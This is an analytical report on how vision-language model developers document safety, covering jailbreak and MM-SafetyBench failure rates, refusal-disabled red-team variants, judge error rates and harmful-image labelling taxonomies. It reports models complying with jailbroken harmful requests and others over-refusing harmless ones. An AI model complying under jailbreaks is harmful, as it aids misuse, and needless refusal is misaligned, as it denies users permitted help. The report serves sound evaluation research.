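| Gemma 4 31B | 12.1 | 25.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 26.4 | 28.4% |
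| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.4 | 40.3% |

Meta also reports how Muse Glimmer and three other models perform on tests of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It rates Muse Glimmer's risk in this area "moderate or lower". It gives the same rating for cyberattacks and loss of control, but marks both ratings as "inferred". Meta bases them on Muse Glimmer being generally weaker than Muse Spark, a larger Meta model that had already received this rating. Marking the inference is good practice because readers would otherwise probably assume that Meta had tested all three risks in the same way.

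The card gives much less detail about training data. Meta says in one sentence that the training content came from public sources, third parties and its own products and services, and that outside vendors and its own staff "curated and enriched" it. The card contains no claim that Meta removed harmful images or text, so there is nothing to check on this point. Meta may well have removed them, since curation can include safety filtering.

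The sentence also doesn't fully describe what Muse Glimmer learned from. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, which means training the smaller model to imitate the larger one, and the card doesn't describe Muse Spark's data separately. The card also mentions a usage policy, but the reposted copy has the placeholder "[link]" instead of the address. Meta's own page may have the working link. A repost can introduce gaps or preserve old ones, which is a good reason to save the developer's original card when scoring documentation.

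### Public data, images screened by others

Apertus 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and accepts images and audio as well as text. Xu and colleagues trained it only on publicly available datasets, and they publish a spreadsheet that lists each dataset with the version they used and its licence. They also release the code they used to prepare the data. The smaller model's image collections contain 821.6 million samples across six training stages.

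The project also publishes a public training summary using the European Commission's template and a voluntary document on transparency and copyright. According to Xu and colleagues, neither document is a claim that the project has met any legal obligation.

Xu and colleagues, the most open of the four developers, applied toxicity filters to the text but mostly left images as the datasets' publishers had filtered them. They blocked downloads from dangerous web addresses to protect the supercomputer's network. The block affected fewer than 0.01 percent of the files in the first large run, and they state that it is not "a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content".

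This is a weaker safety measure than Google's, if Google's filters work as described, but a much more useful disclosure. Readers know that the responsibility lies with the publishers of the image datasets, can look up what each publisher did, and can count the harmful images in a sample. For Gemma 4, they can only decide whether to believe Google. A checklist that recorded only whether a developer says it filtered harmful images would rank Google's disclosure higher, even though it is less useful to anyone who cares about verification.

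To describe their data, Xu and colleagues had a small VLM with 450 million parameters assign every image to a visual category, such as charts, medical images or satellite pictures. They could probably also have run a classifier for sexual or violent images over the same collection. Its errors would have needed measuring, but the work on visual categories shows that a public research project can sort hundreds of millions of images.

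Public data can also be hard to check. The raw version of one source, MINT-1T, takes up about 700 terabytes. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Xu and colleagues found that some of the addresses no longer worked. An auditor who starts a year later can sample only the images that are left, and some addresses may lead to different images.

Even a complete list of datasets doesn't show everything that influenced a model. Apertus reads images through a tokenizer that turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes. This tokenizer came already trained from another project, Emu3.5. Other VLMs rewrote some of the captions. The finished models sometimes claim, particularly in less common languages, that another company made them. Xu and colleagues checked their fine-tuning data and found nothing that would teach this. They suspect the cause is text written by other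 models, either in the web data or in the worked solutions they used for training.

The safety results are the most specific of the four, and many are unflattering. The 8B model complied with 1.3 percent of harmful text requests when testers asked directly, but with 31.5 percent when they used human-written jailbreaks. Training against harmful answers also made the model overcautious. On a set of difficult but mostly harmless requests, its refusals rose from 3.6 percent after the first round of fine-tuning to 81.5 percent at the end. Xu and colleagues warn that some of these requests deserve a refusal, so the rise is more informative than the final figure.

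Before release, the project also ran manual tests in nine areas, including weapons, child sexual abuse and prompt injection through images and other media. A bad enough result could have stopped the release. Because anyone can retrain open weights to remove their refusals, the testers made versions with the refusals disabled, examined what those could do, and gave outside evaluators access to them. This is a sensible design for an open-weight model, but the public can't judge the outcome because the project withholds its test criteria and provides its review only on request.

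### Scores in rivals' documents

Other researchers sometimes publish safety figures that a model's developer leaves out. Xu and colleagues ran MM-SafetyBench, a public test that combines harmful requests with images, on their own models and several others. Their results include image safety scores for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* and Google's model card for Gemma 4 lack.

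| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 22.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 25.1% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 28.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.4% |
| EuroVLM 9B | 52.1% |
| Pixtral 12B (Mistral) | 57.9% |
| Emu3 8B | 66.1% |

Meta's card fills another gap in the same way by reporting a prompt injection result for Qwen3.6-27B. Anyone assessing a model should therefore search the reports on competing models as well as the model's own. Competing developers choose the tests and settings, however, and have a reason to choose ones that favor their own models. Meta and the Apertus project both published comparisons that their own models lost, which is somewhat reassuring. Whether such scores mean what they seem to mean also depends on how the test works.

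The ranking also gives a reason not to treat openness as a sign of safety. Apertus 1.5 has by far the best documentation of the models in the comparison table, but both sizes did worse on this test than Qwen3-VL, whose technical report includes no safety tests.

### Why the documents differ

Developers rarely say why they leave information out, so most explanations are inferences from what they do publish. The usual explanations are legal exposure, competition, company habit and the purpose of the model. Comparing four developers that differ in size, funding and country can't show which matters most, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

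Legal risk is a good explanation for why some developers don't list their datasets. A company that names its sources tells copyright owners that it used their work, and one developer interviewed by Tang and colleagues gave copyright as a reason for not distributing data. Apertus is consistent with this explanation. Xu and colleagues left out datasets with non-commercial, research-only or share-alike licences and, where they could, removed pages whose owners had opted out of crawling, even if the owner opted out after the page was collected. This made publishing the list less legally risky. Disclosure is harder for Meta, which uses data from third parties and from its own users, because contracts or privacy law may prevent it from saying more.

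The same explanation doesn't work for safety results, because a score on a public test doesn't show whether a model was trained on copyrighted images. It partly applies to counts of removed material. Publishing the number of pornographic images a filter caught carries little legal risk, but a company might hesitate to publish a count of CSAM because that would mean admitting it had downloaded illegal images.

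Competition explains why Alibaba keeps its in-house images private, but not why the Qwen team's report has no safety section. Competition gives companies a reason to guard the methods and data that make their models good, as another of Tang and colleagues' interviewees did. But the Qwen team publishes much of its recipe and says little about safety, although safety information would help a rival far less. Competition can also encourage disclosure, as it may have done with Meta's comparison of privacy and hijacking scores.

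Some evidence suggests that habit shapes what companies publish about their models. Meta's sentence about Muse Glimmer's data closely resembles its statement about Llama 4. The Gemma team writes that its pretraining and its approach to assessing risk follow those of earlier models, and Apertus 1.5 keeps the data rules of version 1.0. Chae and colleagues found that the developer predicted a model card's safety vocabulary better than the model's popularity did. Habit can explain why a practice continues, but not why Alibaba published the accuracy of its safety labels for Qwen3Guard and nothing similar for Qwen3-VL in the same year.

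The Apertus project gives another reason for secrecy. It says its manual test criteria could help people who want to misuse the model. This is convincing for instructions on testing weapons knowledge, but much less so for an overall failure rate or the name of an image filter. None of the three companies gives this reason for leaving those out.

Of the possible explanations, the model's purpose best fits what each developer publishes. Xu and colleagues want to offer public bodies and regulated industries an alternative to depending on a few companies. They argue that these users need a model with fixed and documented behaviour, so documentation is part of what they offer. Meta built Muse Glimmer to act as an agent and published scores for agent risks. Qwen3Guard is a safety tool, so its users need to know how accurate its labels are, while the Qwen team mainly describes Qwen3-VL's capabilities.

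Google says it tested every size of Gemma 4 with images, but the model card leaves out the numbers and gives no reason for doing so. Google presents open models as part of businesses' infrastructure and tells those businesses that security is paramount, so publishing the numbers would seem to serve the customers it has in mind.

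## Judging a published safety evaluation

Two teams have tested Qwen3-VL with MM-SafetyBench. Xu and colleagues found that 22.0 percent of the test's harmful requests succeeded against the 8B version. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, found unsafe answers to only 10.1 percent. They label their results "Qwen3-VL", the name of the whole model family, so a difference in model size may explain part of the gap. The teams may also have used different settings or different standards for calling an answer unsafe. Neither percentage is much use to a reader who doesn't know which of these differences matter.

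### What a result has to state

A usable safety result includes the following details:

- The model version, with its size and any compression. A developer may keep training a model after testing it, so early results may not apply to the version people download. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how companies test for severe risks, notes when a company ran its final tests on the released version. Many people also run open weights in a compressed form that the developer may never have tested.
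- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, a study of image-text safety by researchers at Apple, gave Gemini 1.5 the same unsafe requests under two sets of instructions. It refused 90.8 percent of them when the instructions stressed harmlessness, but 53.9 percent when they stressed helpfulness.
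- The test set, with a result for each harm category. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, sent harmful text requests to five open-weight models. They gave real help with 14.7 percent of the requests about human trafficking and 85.7 percent of those about designing surveillance systems. An average would hide both figures.
- The share of items with images. Suppose a model fails 1 percent of 900 text prompts and 20 percent of 100 image prompts. Its overall failure rate is 2.9 percent, which gives no hint of the problem with images.
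- Who or what judged the answers, and what the judge saw. Most teams now use another AI model as the judge. If it reads only the answer, it can miss a harm that depends on the picture.
- The judge's error rate, measured against people. Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, compared their AI judge with human annotators on 200 records and found that they agreed on 92.5 percent of the decisions about how the model had responded. Large companies have trouble with judges too: OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 mentions "grader issues" that the company planned to address later.
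- The number of samples, including any that the testers discarded. Li and Liu could score 1,180 of their 1,181 scenarios for Qwen3-VL 8B but only 1,032 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because some outputs were missing or unreadable. Repeats also add less information than new prompts. Bugaud asked each question three times, and allowing for this made the confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide.
- A confidence interval, which shows how far luck in the choice of prompts could have moved the result.
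- The rate of needless refusals, measured on harmless requests. Without it, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

A safety test without harmless items can be misleading. Palaskar and colleagues asked models to label image-text pairs as safe or unsafe. GLM-4.1V, an open-weight VLM, was right 99.5 percent of the time on MSTS, where every pair is unsafe, but 40.8 percent of the time on the researchers' own test, where only a third are. Labeling every pair unsafe would have scored 100 percent on MSTS and 33 percent on the other test, so GLM-4.1V was probably labeling nearly every pair unsafe.

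### A worked example

Suppose a developer sends a model 400 harmful requests with images, and the judge marks 12 of the answers as harmful. The observed rate is 12/400, or 3 percent. One standard formula for the 95 percent interval, Wilson's, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.03), n is the number of prompts (400) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 percent. If another model gave 20 harmful answers to 400 similar prompts, its 5 percent rate wouldn't be good evidence that it was less safe, because two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 15 percent of the time.

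The interval accounts for chance in the sample but not for the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the 12 it found are about 80 percent of the total. The best estimate is then 12/0.8, or 15 harmful answers, about 3.8 percent. The interval rises to about 2.2 to 6.5 percent, and it should be a little wider because the judge's miss rate is also an estimate.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the same judge also flags 1 percent of harmless answers, about four of its 12 flags are mistakes. The other eight are 80 percent of the real number, which gives 10 harmful answers, or 2.5 percent. A developer that reports only one kind of judge error therefore leaves readers unable to tell whether 3 percent is too high or too low. (The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that counts harmful images in a dataset.)

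### Why text results don't carry over to images

A developer could test its model on thousands of harmful sentences and, separately, on thousands of harmful pictures without ever testing sentences and pictures that are concerning only in combination. For example, a photograph of a rooftop and the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each harmless alone, but together they may come from someone thinking about suicide.

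Palaskar and colleagues built VLSU around such combinations. They used an AI model to suggest subjects, searched for real photographs of them, and generated a question or remark to go with each photograph. People then rated the image, the text and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers requests that touch on a harmful subject for a legitimate reason, such as a question about the history of a genocide. Of the 27 possible patterns of three ratings, 17 occurred. The test has 8,187 image-text pairs in 15 harm categories.

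Seventeen models rated the image-text pairs. When the image and the text were both clearly unsafe, most models were right more than 90 percent of the time. When each was safe on its own but the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20 and 55 percent.

The lower range is less certain than it looks. It comes from the five models whose results the researchers plotted by pattern, and the test seems to contain only about 40 pairs of this kind. With so few pairs, a model's true accuracy could easily be 15 points higher or lower. But adding 15 points to 55 percent gives 70, which is still well short of 90, so the drop is real.

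The researchers also checked how the models rated the image alone and the text alone. In 34 percent of the errors they analysed, the model had rated both correctly but got the combination wrong. Better image recognition wouldn't fix these errors, and neither would a filter that checks the two inputs separately.

Models also did better on text alone. GPT-4o rated 79.0 percent of the texts correctly but only 51.3 percent of the combinations, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B rated 75.2 percent of the texts and 60.8 percent of the combinations correctly. Part of this gap arises because more of the combinations are borderline, which is hard for models to recognize. VLSU's main test measures whether a model can label a danger, but a model that mislabels a combination might still answer it carefully.

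Tests of actual answers support the same conclusion, though. Apertus 1.5 8B complied with 1.3 percent of direct requests in text but failed 38.0 percent of the time on MM-SafetyBench. The two tests use different requests, so the gap can't all be attributed to images, but anyone who saw only the text result would have badly misjudged the model.

### Safe answers for the wrong reason

Suppose a VLM refuses whenever it sees a knife. It will pass a test that pairs pictures of knives with requests for help stabbing people, but it will also refuse to help a cook and miss a threat that involves a rope. Its test score is accurate but is a poor guide to how it will behave with other pictures.

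Li and Liu designed EviSafe to detect this. Each of its 1,181 scenarios comes with a description of the right response and of the words or objects that make it right. The researchers query the model in three ways:

1. They give it the image and text, and it answers as it would answer a user.
2. They give it the same input but ask it to report the risk and the evidence for it instead of answering.
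3. They change the decisive evidence, for example by replacing a threatening phrase in the image, and see whether the answer changes as it should. There are 2,452 of these altered versions.

An AI judge, GPT-5.4, compares the outputs with the descriptions. Li and Liu ran the test on eleven VLMs and scored 12,459 records, each covering one model and one scenario. The model responded appropriately but gave an incomplete or wrong account of the risk in 29.8 percent of the records, and it got both right in only 9.8 percent. About three quarters of the appropriate responses therefore lacked an adequate account of the risk.

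The models may still have noticed the danger in some of those cases. A model's report may not reflect what determined its answer, and some models are bad at filling in the required structured form. The altered versions are better evidence because they test behaviour. In scenarios where an edit removed the danger, a model should have been cautious before the edit and helpful after it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did both 58.4 percent of the time, the largest Qwen3-VL 55.2 percent, and the worst model 30.4 percent.

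A model can fail this test by missing a danger or by staying cautious after an edit removes it. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 77.9 percent of the original dangers, but in a quarter of those cases it remained cautious after the edit. It had the lowest rate of unsafe compliance, 20.7 percent compared with 38.7 percent for the largest Qwen3-VL, but the judge classed 29.6 percent of its records as needless refusals. A company choosing between the two models would need their rates of both unsafe compliance and needless refusal, which are easiest to get from a published evaluation that pairs each dangerous request with a nearly identical harmless one.

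### Developers' reports and outside tests

Outsiders usually describe their tests in more detail than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer release reports with 183 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored each on seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental cost: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62.

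The method accounts for some of this gap. Reuel and colleagues gave a developer a zero when it reported nothing, but they found outside evaluations by searching for them, so an outsider who never tested a model didn't lower the average. The scores also measure detail, and a detailed evaluation can still be wrong.

Reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined, and some developers now give less detail about sensitive content, the subject closest to the safety tests discussed here. Meta scored 3 on sensitive content for its first two Llama models and 1 for every later Llama release in the comparison, including Llama 4, which accepts images. Google scored 2 for Gemma 2 and 1 for Gemma 3. One developer told the researchers that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

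For Qwen3-VL, outside tests matter even more because the Qwen team's technical report has no safety results. Ma and colleagues tested seven models that were current in January 2026, five of them with image input. They used four sets of ordinary harmful requests and three sets of jailbreak attacks. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, counting refusals as safe.

| Test | Prompts | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL | Gemini 3 Pro | Doubao 1.8 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
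|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeSafetyBench | 390 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 72.9 | 60.5 | 55.4 |
| MIS (several images) | 510 | 90.2 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 67.1 | 65.1 |
| USB-SafeBench | 3,785 | 92.7 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| SIUO (safe image, safe text) | 167 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 87.4 |
| Average, ordinary requests | | 92.1 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| VLJailbreakBench | 2,738 | 98.5 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 41.7 | 45.7 |
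| JailbreakV-28K | 360 | 98.3 | 86.2 | 74.3 | 55.6 | 76.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| Average, attacks | | 97.2 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 58.7 | 68.3 |

Qwen3-VL came second on both averages, ahead of three closed models, including one from xAI. But its safe rate ranged from 60.6 to 98.2 percent across tests, so the choice of test mattered more than its rank.

The averages also need care because each test counts equally, so the 167 prompts in SIUO have as much influence as the 3,785 in USB-SafeBench. Qwen3-VL's average falls from 83.3 percent on ordinary requests to 78.9 percent under attack, but counting every prompt equally gives 80.0 and 79.9 percent. Ma and colleagues state in their abstract that all the models became substantially less safe under attack, but in the tests with images, GPT-5.2 did better on the attacks than on the ordinary requests, and Grok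 4.1 Fast did about the same on both.

The SIUO results are the most puzzling. This test pairs images and text that are safe separately but dangerous together. Models did worst on this kind of pair in VLSU, yet every model scored above 87 percent here. The choice of judge may explain these scores better than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that models handle this danger comparatively well. The judge, Qwen3Guard, classifies text, so it could rate "It's good to try new things" as safe even when the user has just sent a photograph of a rooftop. Models may also answer carefully without being able to label the danger, which would reconcile the two studies.

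Ma and colleagues do well on the checklist's items for test sets, prompt counts and images, and they name their judge, Qwen3Guard. However, they don't report the judge's error rate, confidence intervals or the rate of needless refusals for their image results. Qwen3Guard comes from the same team as Qwen3-VL, so the two may share blind spots. The results are still useful, and the low score on VLJailbreakBench is a good reason for a company to run its own attacks before deploying Qwen3-VL, but the results aren't precise enough to show that Qwen3-VL is safer than Gemini 3 Pro.

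### Leaving safeguards to downstream users

Developers of open-weight models can argue that the companies building products on their models add their own safeguards, as Meta advises in its card for Muse Glimmer. This argument has some merit because a hospital needs a model that will discuss photographs of wounds and a children's game doesn't, so one level of caution can't suit both.

The reply is strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers and can filter every request. People who download the model can run it without a filter, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to add one. The only safeguard left is then the model's own behaviour, which further training can weaken.

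Bugaud's text experiments give an idea of how large the difference might be. The five open-weight models ran locally with no system prompt or filter, and in the worst category they helped with 85.7 percent of harmful requests. Bugaud then sent the same requests to five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product with its own instructions and possibly its own filters. The highest rate for any closed model in any category was 40.4 percent, and four of the five gave no help in four of the seven categories. The lower rates are consistent with safeguards working well, but the closed models may also have been safer to begin with.

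A company that adds safeguards still needs results for the bare model to know how effective those safeguards must be. In Ma and colleagues' tests, 39.4 percent of Qwen3-VL's answers to VLJailbreakBench were unsafe. A filter that caught 90 percent of those would still let through unsafe answers to almost 4 percent of the prompts. If the bare model had failed 3 percent of the time, the same filter would let through 0.3 percent. A filter that can't see the image will probably be less accurate on VLSU's combinations of image and text than in its published results.

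A developer could serve both groups by publishing separate results for the weights alone and for the weights with a named filter that users can also download. Google tested Gemma 4's weights alone, and Meta tested Muse Glimmer with such a filter on chat and image questions, but neither company's model card gives the failure rates.

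## Making a claim about harmful-content labels testable

A statement such as "our data was annotated for harmful content and filtered" combines a label claim with a process claim, and almost no finding could contradict it. It would be true if an employee had labelled a hundred images and deleted one. Because it doesn't define "harmful", it would also be true if the developer had removed every beer advertisement and kept all the pornography.

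The card for Lantern-VL, the invented model, has the same problem. Its developer crawled 400 million image-text pairs and "removed unsafe images". Seven additions would turn that into a statement that could be false:

1. The harm taxonomy, meaning the full set of harm categories and the rules for assigning items to them. Category names aren't enough, since "violence" may or may not include a boxing match.
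2. The unit that got a label: the image, the caption or the pair. If another model rewrote the captions, the developer should say which version it labelled.
3. The training stage and the data source.
4. The labeller. For people, this means how many there were and what instructions they had. For a model, it means the exact version and prompt.
5. The threshold. Most classifiers give each item a score, and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a dataset look cleaner without changing a single image.
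6. The number of items labelled and the number flagged in each category.
7. What the developer did with the flagged items. It may have deleted them, kept them with a label or used them to teach the model to refuse, and "filtered" could describe any of these.

The version below uses LlavaGuard, an open safety classifier (Helff, Friedrich et al., 2024). It takes an image and a written policy and returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a short explanation.

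> We used LlavaGuard-0.5B with its default policy to label all 400 million images in Lantern-VL's web-crawled pretraining data, without their captions. We flagged an image when LlavaGuard gave "Unsafe" a probability of at least 0.5. This flagged 6.1 million images: 2.9 million for nudity, 1.4 million for sexual content, 0.9 million for weapons or drugs, and 0.9 million in the other six categories. We deleted 5.2 million of these and kept the weapons and drugs images with their labels. We later used 20,000 of the deleted images to train Lantern-VL to refuse harmful requests.

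Anyone with the data could now catch a false statement by running the same labeller on random samples of 10,000 images. It should flag about 150 images in a sample from the original crawl. In a sample from the filtered data, it should flag about 23, all for weapons or drugs. A count of 100 in the filtered sample would mean that the developer had skipped part of the collection, used a different threshold or failed to delete flagged images. Without the last sentence of the statement, readers would assume that the model never saw the deleted images.

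The labelling would take little compute compared with training a VLM. Helff and colleagues measured 0.075 seconds per image for the 0.5B model on one A100, a common data-centre chip. At that speed, 400 million images would take about 350 days on one chip, or less than six days on 64.

The statement could be true even if the labels were bad. To judge the labels, a reader needs to know what the policy counts as unsafe and how often the labeller applies it correctly.

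### The same pictures under three taxonomies

LlavaGuard's default policy has nine categories. Each has a list of things that an image "should not" contain and a list of things that it "can". SafeVision, an image classifier introduced by Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) in *SafeVision*, has ten categories, one of which is "Safe", and defines the others mostly through examples. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who built Apertus.)

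*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents HarmFormer, a model that classifies the text of web pages and can't process images. For each of five harms, it separates "topical" pages that discuss the harm, such as an encyclopedia article on the history of riots, from "toxic" pages that are themselves harmful, such as a guide to buying drugs on the dark web. A developer could use the same distinction to classify the page where an image appeared.

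The table applies the written rules by hand to three borderline images. The trained models could answer differently.

| Image | LlavaGuard, default policy | SafeVision | HarmFormer's split, applied to the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| News photograph of soldiers firing in a war | Unclear: the policy forbids people "engaging in violence" but allows educational content | Violence: the definition lists war and combat scenes | Topical in a news report, toxic on a page that celebrates the killing |
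| Clinical photograph of a breast examination | Probably safe: the policy forbids exposed breasts but allows educational content on the body | Unclear: one line covers any exposed breast, another implies an exception for education | Topical on a medical page |
| 1930s photograph of a street hung with swastika flags | Probably safe: the policy allows discussion of historical hate | Hate: the definition lists the swastika and makes no exception for history | Topical on a history page, toxic on a neo-Nazi one |

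A literal reader of SafeVision's rules would also label a pirate flag as hate, because the list of hate symbols includes the skull and crossbones. The rules classify floods as disasters, and ballot boxes and politicians as political content. Xu, Pan and colleagues cite the usage policies of image-generation companies in support of these categories. Those companies have reasons to refuse to generate a fake flood or a fake politician. A developer that used the same rules to clean training data could truthfully say it had removed harmful content, but its model would have been trained on hardly any pictures of elections.

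Different definitions of harmful content can produce totals that differ several-fold for the same dataset. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, it put 36,000 images in the category for weapons and substance abuse but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. Its policy allows weapons in a legal and safe setting. SafeVision's definition covers any image containing a gun, a knife, a cigarette or alcohol, so nearly all 36,000 would probably count. Mendu and colleagues labelled 3.9 percent of a sample from FineWeb, a public text dataset, as toxic and another 10.6 percent as topical. A developer could report 3.9 or 14.5 percent of the same pages as harmful, depending on whether it counted the topical pages, such as news and health pages.

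The exceptions for news, education and history are also hard to apply when labelling images alone. They depend on a picture's purpose, which is usually clear from the caption or page but often not from the picture itself. The same picture of a street with swastika flags could appear in a school lesson or on a recruitment poster. Lantern-VL's developer labelled images without captions, so its labeller would have had to guess the purpose.

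### When the policy is an input

LlavaGuard is given its policy with each image, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. If the policy marks a category as "non-violating", the correct verdict on an image in that category changes from unsafe to safe. Helff and colleagues trained LlavaGuard on such examples and tested it on others, and it followed the changes much better than most of the models they compared it with. A claim that names only the labeller is incomplete, since two developers could run the same version of LlavaGuard on the same images with different policies and honestly report different results.

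It is less clear whether LlavaGuard can follow a policy unlike those it was trained on. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and edited each to make a safe version, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the 62 pairs under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive policy to 59 percent under the strictest, which forbids even images of kissing.

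Under the most permissive policy, the right answer was always "safe". LlavaGuard-7B gave that answer 49 percent of the time and LlavaGuard-0.5B only 11 percent. These policies are deliberately odd, and a model that rates everything safe would get a perfect score on this one, but the result shows that a model can take a policy as input and largely fail to apply it. A developer that writes its own rules therefore has to publish them in full and test the labeller under them, rather than rely on LlavaGuard's published accuracy.

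### How far labellers agree

The best check on a written guide is to have two people use it to label the same items separately and see how often they agree. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages this way, then discussed the disagreements and used them to refine the guide. The agreement figure from before the discussion is the one worth publishing, because afterwards the labellers have persuaded each other.

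Raw agreement is misleading when harmful items are rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 images:

| | Second person flags | Second person passes |
|---|---|---|
| First person flags | 20 | 15 |
| First person passes | 15 | 950 |

They agree on 970 images, or 97 percent. But each flags only 35, so they would agree on most images even if they flagged at random. The chance of both flagging an image would be 0.035 × 0.035, and the chance of both passing it 0.965 × 0.965, for a total of about 0.932. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

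κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa here is (0.970 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When one person flagged an image, the other flagged it only 57 percent of the time.

The gap can be even wider with real data. Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard and Llava, the general-purpose VLM that LlavaGuard was built from, on ImageNet with the same policy. The totals were similar, with LlavaGuard flagging about 20,000 images and Llava about 23,000, but Llava flagged only 22 percent of the images that LlavaGuard flagged. Based on these figures, the two models agreed on about 97 percent of ImageNet, with a kappa of roughly 0.19.

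Published kappas for people labelling unsafe images vary a lot. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers. Two people labelled each of its 12,932 images, and a third settled disagreements. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), two people agreed on 88.5 percent of images, with a kappa of 0.63. Two labellers in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) agreed about as often on another task, 89.6 percent of the time, but their kappa was 0.72.

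A better guide can't remove all of this disagreement. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 when judging safety in context but only 0.63 on malicious image edits, because harmful intent was sometimes hard to infer from the edited image alone. The exceptions for news and education probably cause the same difficulty.

Kappa also depends on the share of harmful items in the sample. If the two people in the example had both flagged 470 images, both passed 500 and again disagreed on 30, raw agreement would still be 97 percent, but kappa would be 0.94. Researchers often search for harmful images to fill a test set, as Qu and colleagues did, so their kappas aren't comparable with those from a random sample of web images. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing all four counts for each category.

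High agreement doesn't make labels correct, either. Two careful people with SafeVision's guide would agree that the pirate flag is hate.

### Testing the labeller

To measure a labeller's error rates, a developer needs a held-out set of human-labelled items that were not used to train the labeller or choose its threshold. LlavaGuard's held-out set has 824 items. On these, the 0.5B model had a balanced accuracy of 88.7 percent, which is the average of its accuracy on unsafe items and its accuracy on safe items.

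The choice of test items affects this number. Helff and colleagues also marked which images were clear-cut and which were borderline, and the 0.5B model scored 93.0 percent on the clear-cut images and 84.4 percent on the borderline ones. A test without borderline images would therefore give it too high a score. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* used such a test, discarding the 258 images on which its two labellers disagreed. It then chose between two safety checkers by plain accuracy, and the chosen one scored 80.2 percent. Of the 1,992 remaining images, 1,697 were safe, so a checker that called everything safe would have scored 85.2 percent. Instead of accuracy, a developer should report sensitivity (the share of harmful items that the labeller flags) and specificity (the share of harmless items that it passes).

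People should also label the items before they see the model's answer. In a separate study, Helff et al. showed three colleagues LlavaGuard's verdicts on 105 images each and asked whether they were correct. The colleagues accepted 88 percent of the safety ratings. However, they had already read the model's explanation, which suggested that they should agree, and disagreeing took longer because marking a verdict "incorrect" opened three more menus to fill in. The 88 percent is also not corrected for chance agreement.

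### Models that check models

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use one model to label the data and another to check the labels. This works only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hateful images and the labelling model misses 200 of them. If the checking model also misses a fifth of hateful images, but its errors are independent of the first model's, it would find about 160 of the 200. If it instead misses 90 percent of those 200, it finds only 20, and the developer concludes that the labels are nearly perfect.

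Shared errors of this kind are common. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, and Q16, a much smaller classifier, had labeled safe. The images included swastika tattoos and a widely used antisemitic caricature. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared a small classifier called Jev with several large language models on judging text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent.

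A stronger checker may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, or when they share a developer or base architecture. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that more expensive models repeated the mistakes of cheaper models from the same companies. Both results come from text, but Qu and colleagues' 58 images are a reason to expect the same with pictures.

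HarmFormer shows how shared errors can get into a headline score. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label web pages, trained HarmFormer on those labels, and tested it on more pages that GPT-4o had labelled. HarmFormer's F1 score was 0.85, but this measures how closely it matches GPT-4o's labels. For self-harm it scored 0.88 against those labels, although GPT-4o had scored only 0.69 on that category against the human experts, based on just 12 toxic pages. The researchers say many of the pages HarmFormer wrongly flags are news reports, an error it learned from GPT-4o's labels. On a separate set of short texts with independent labels, its F1 was 0.73.

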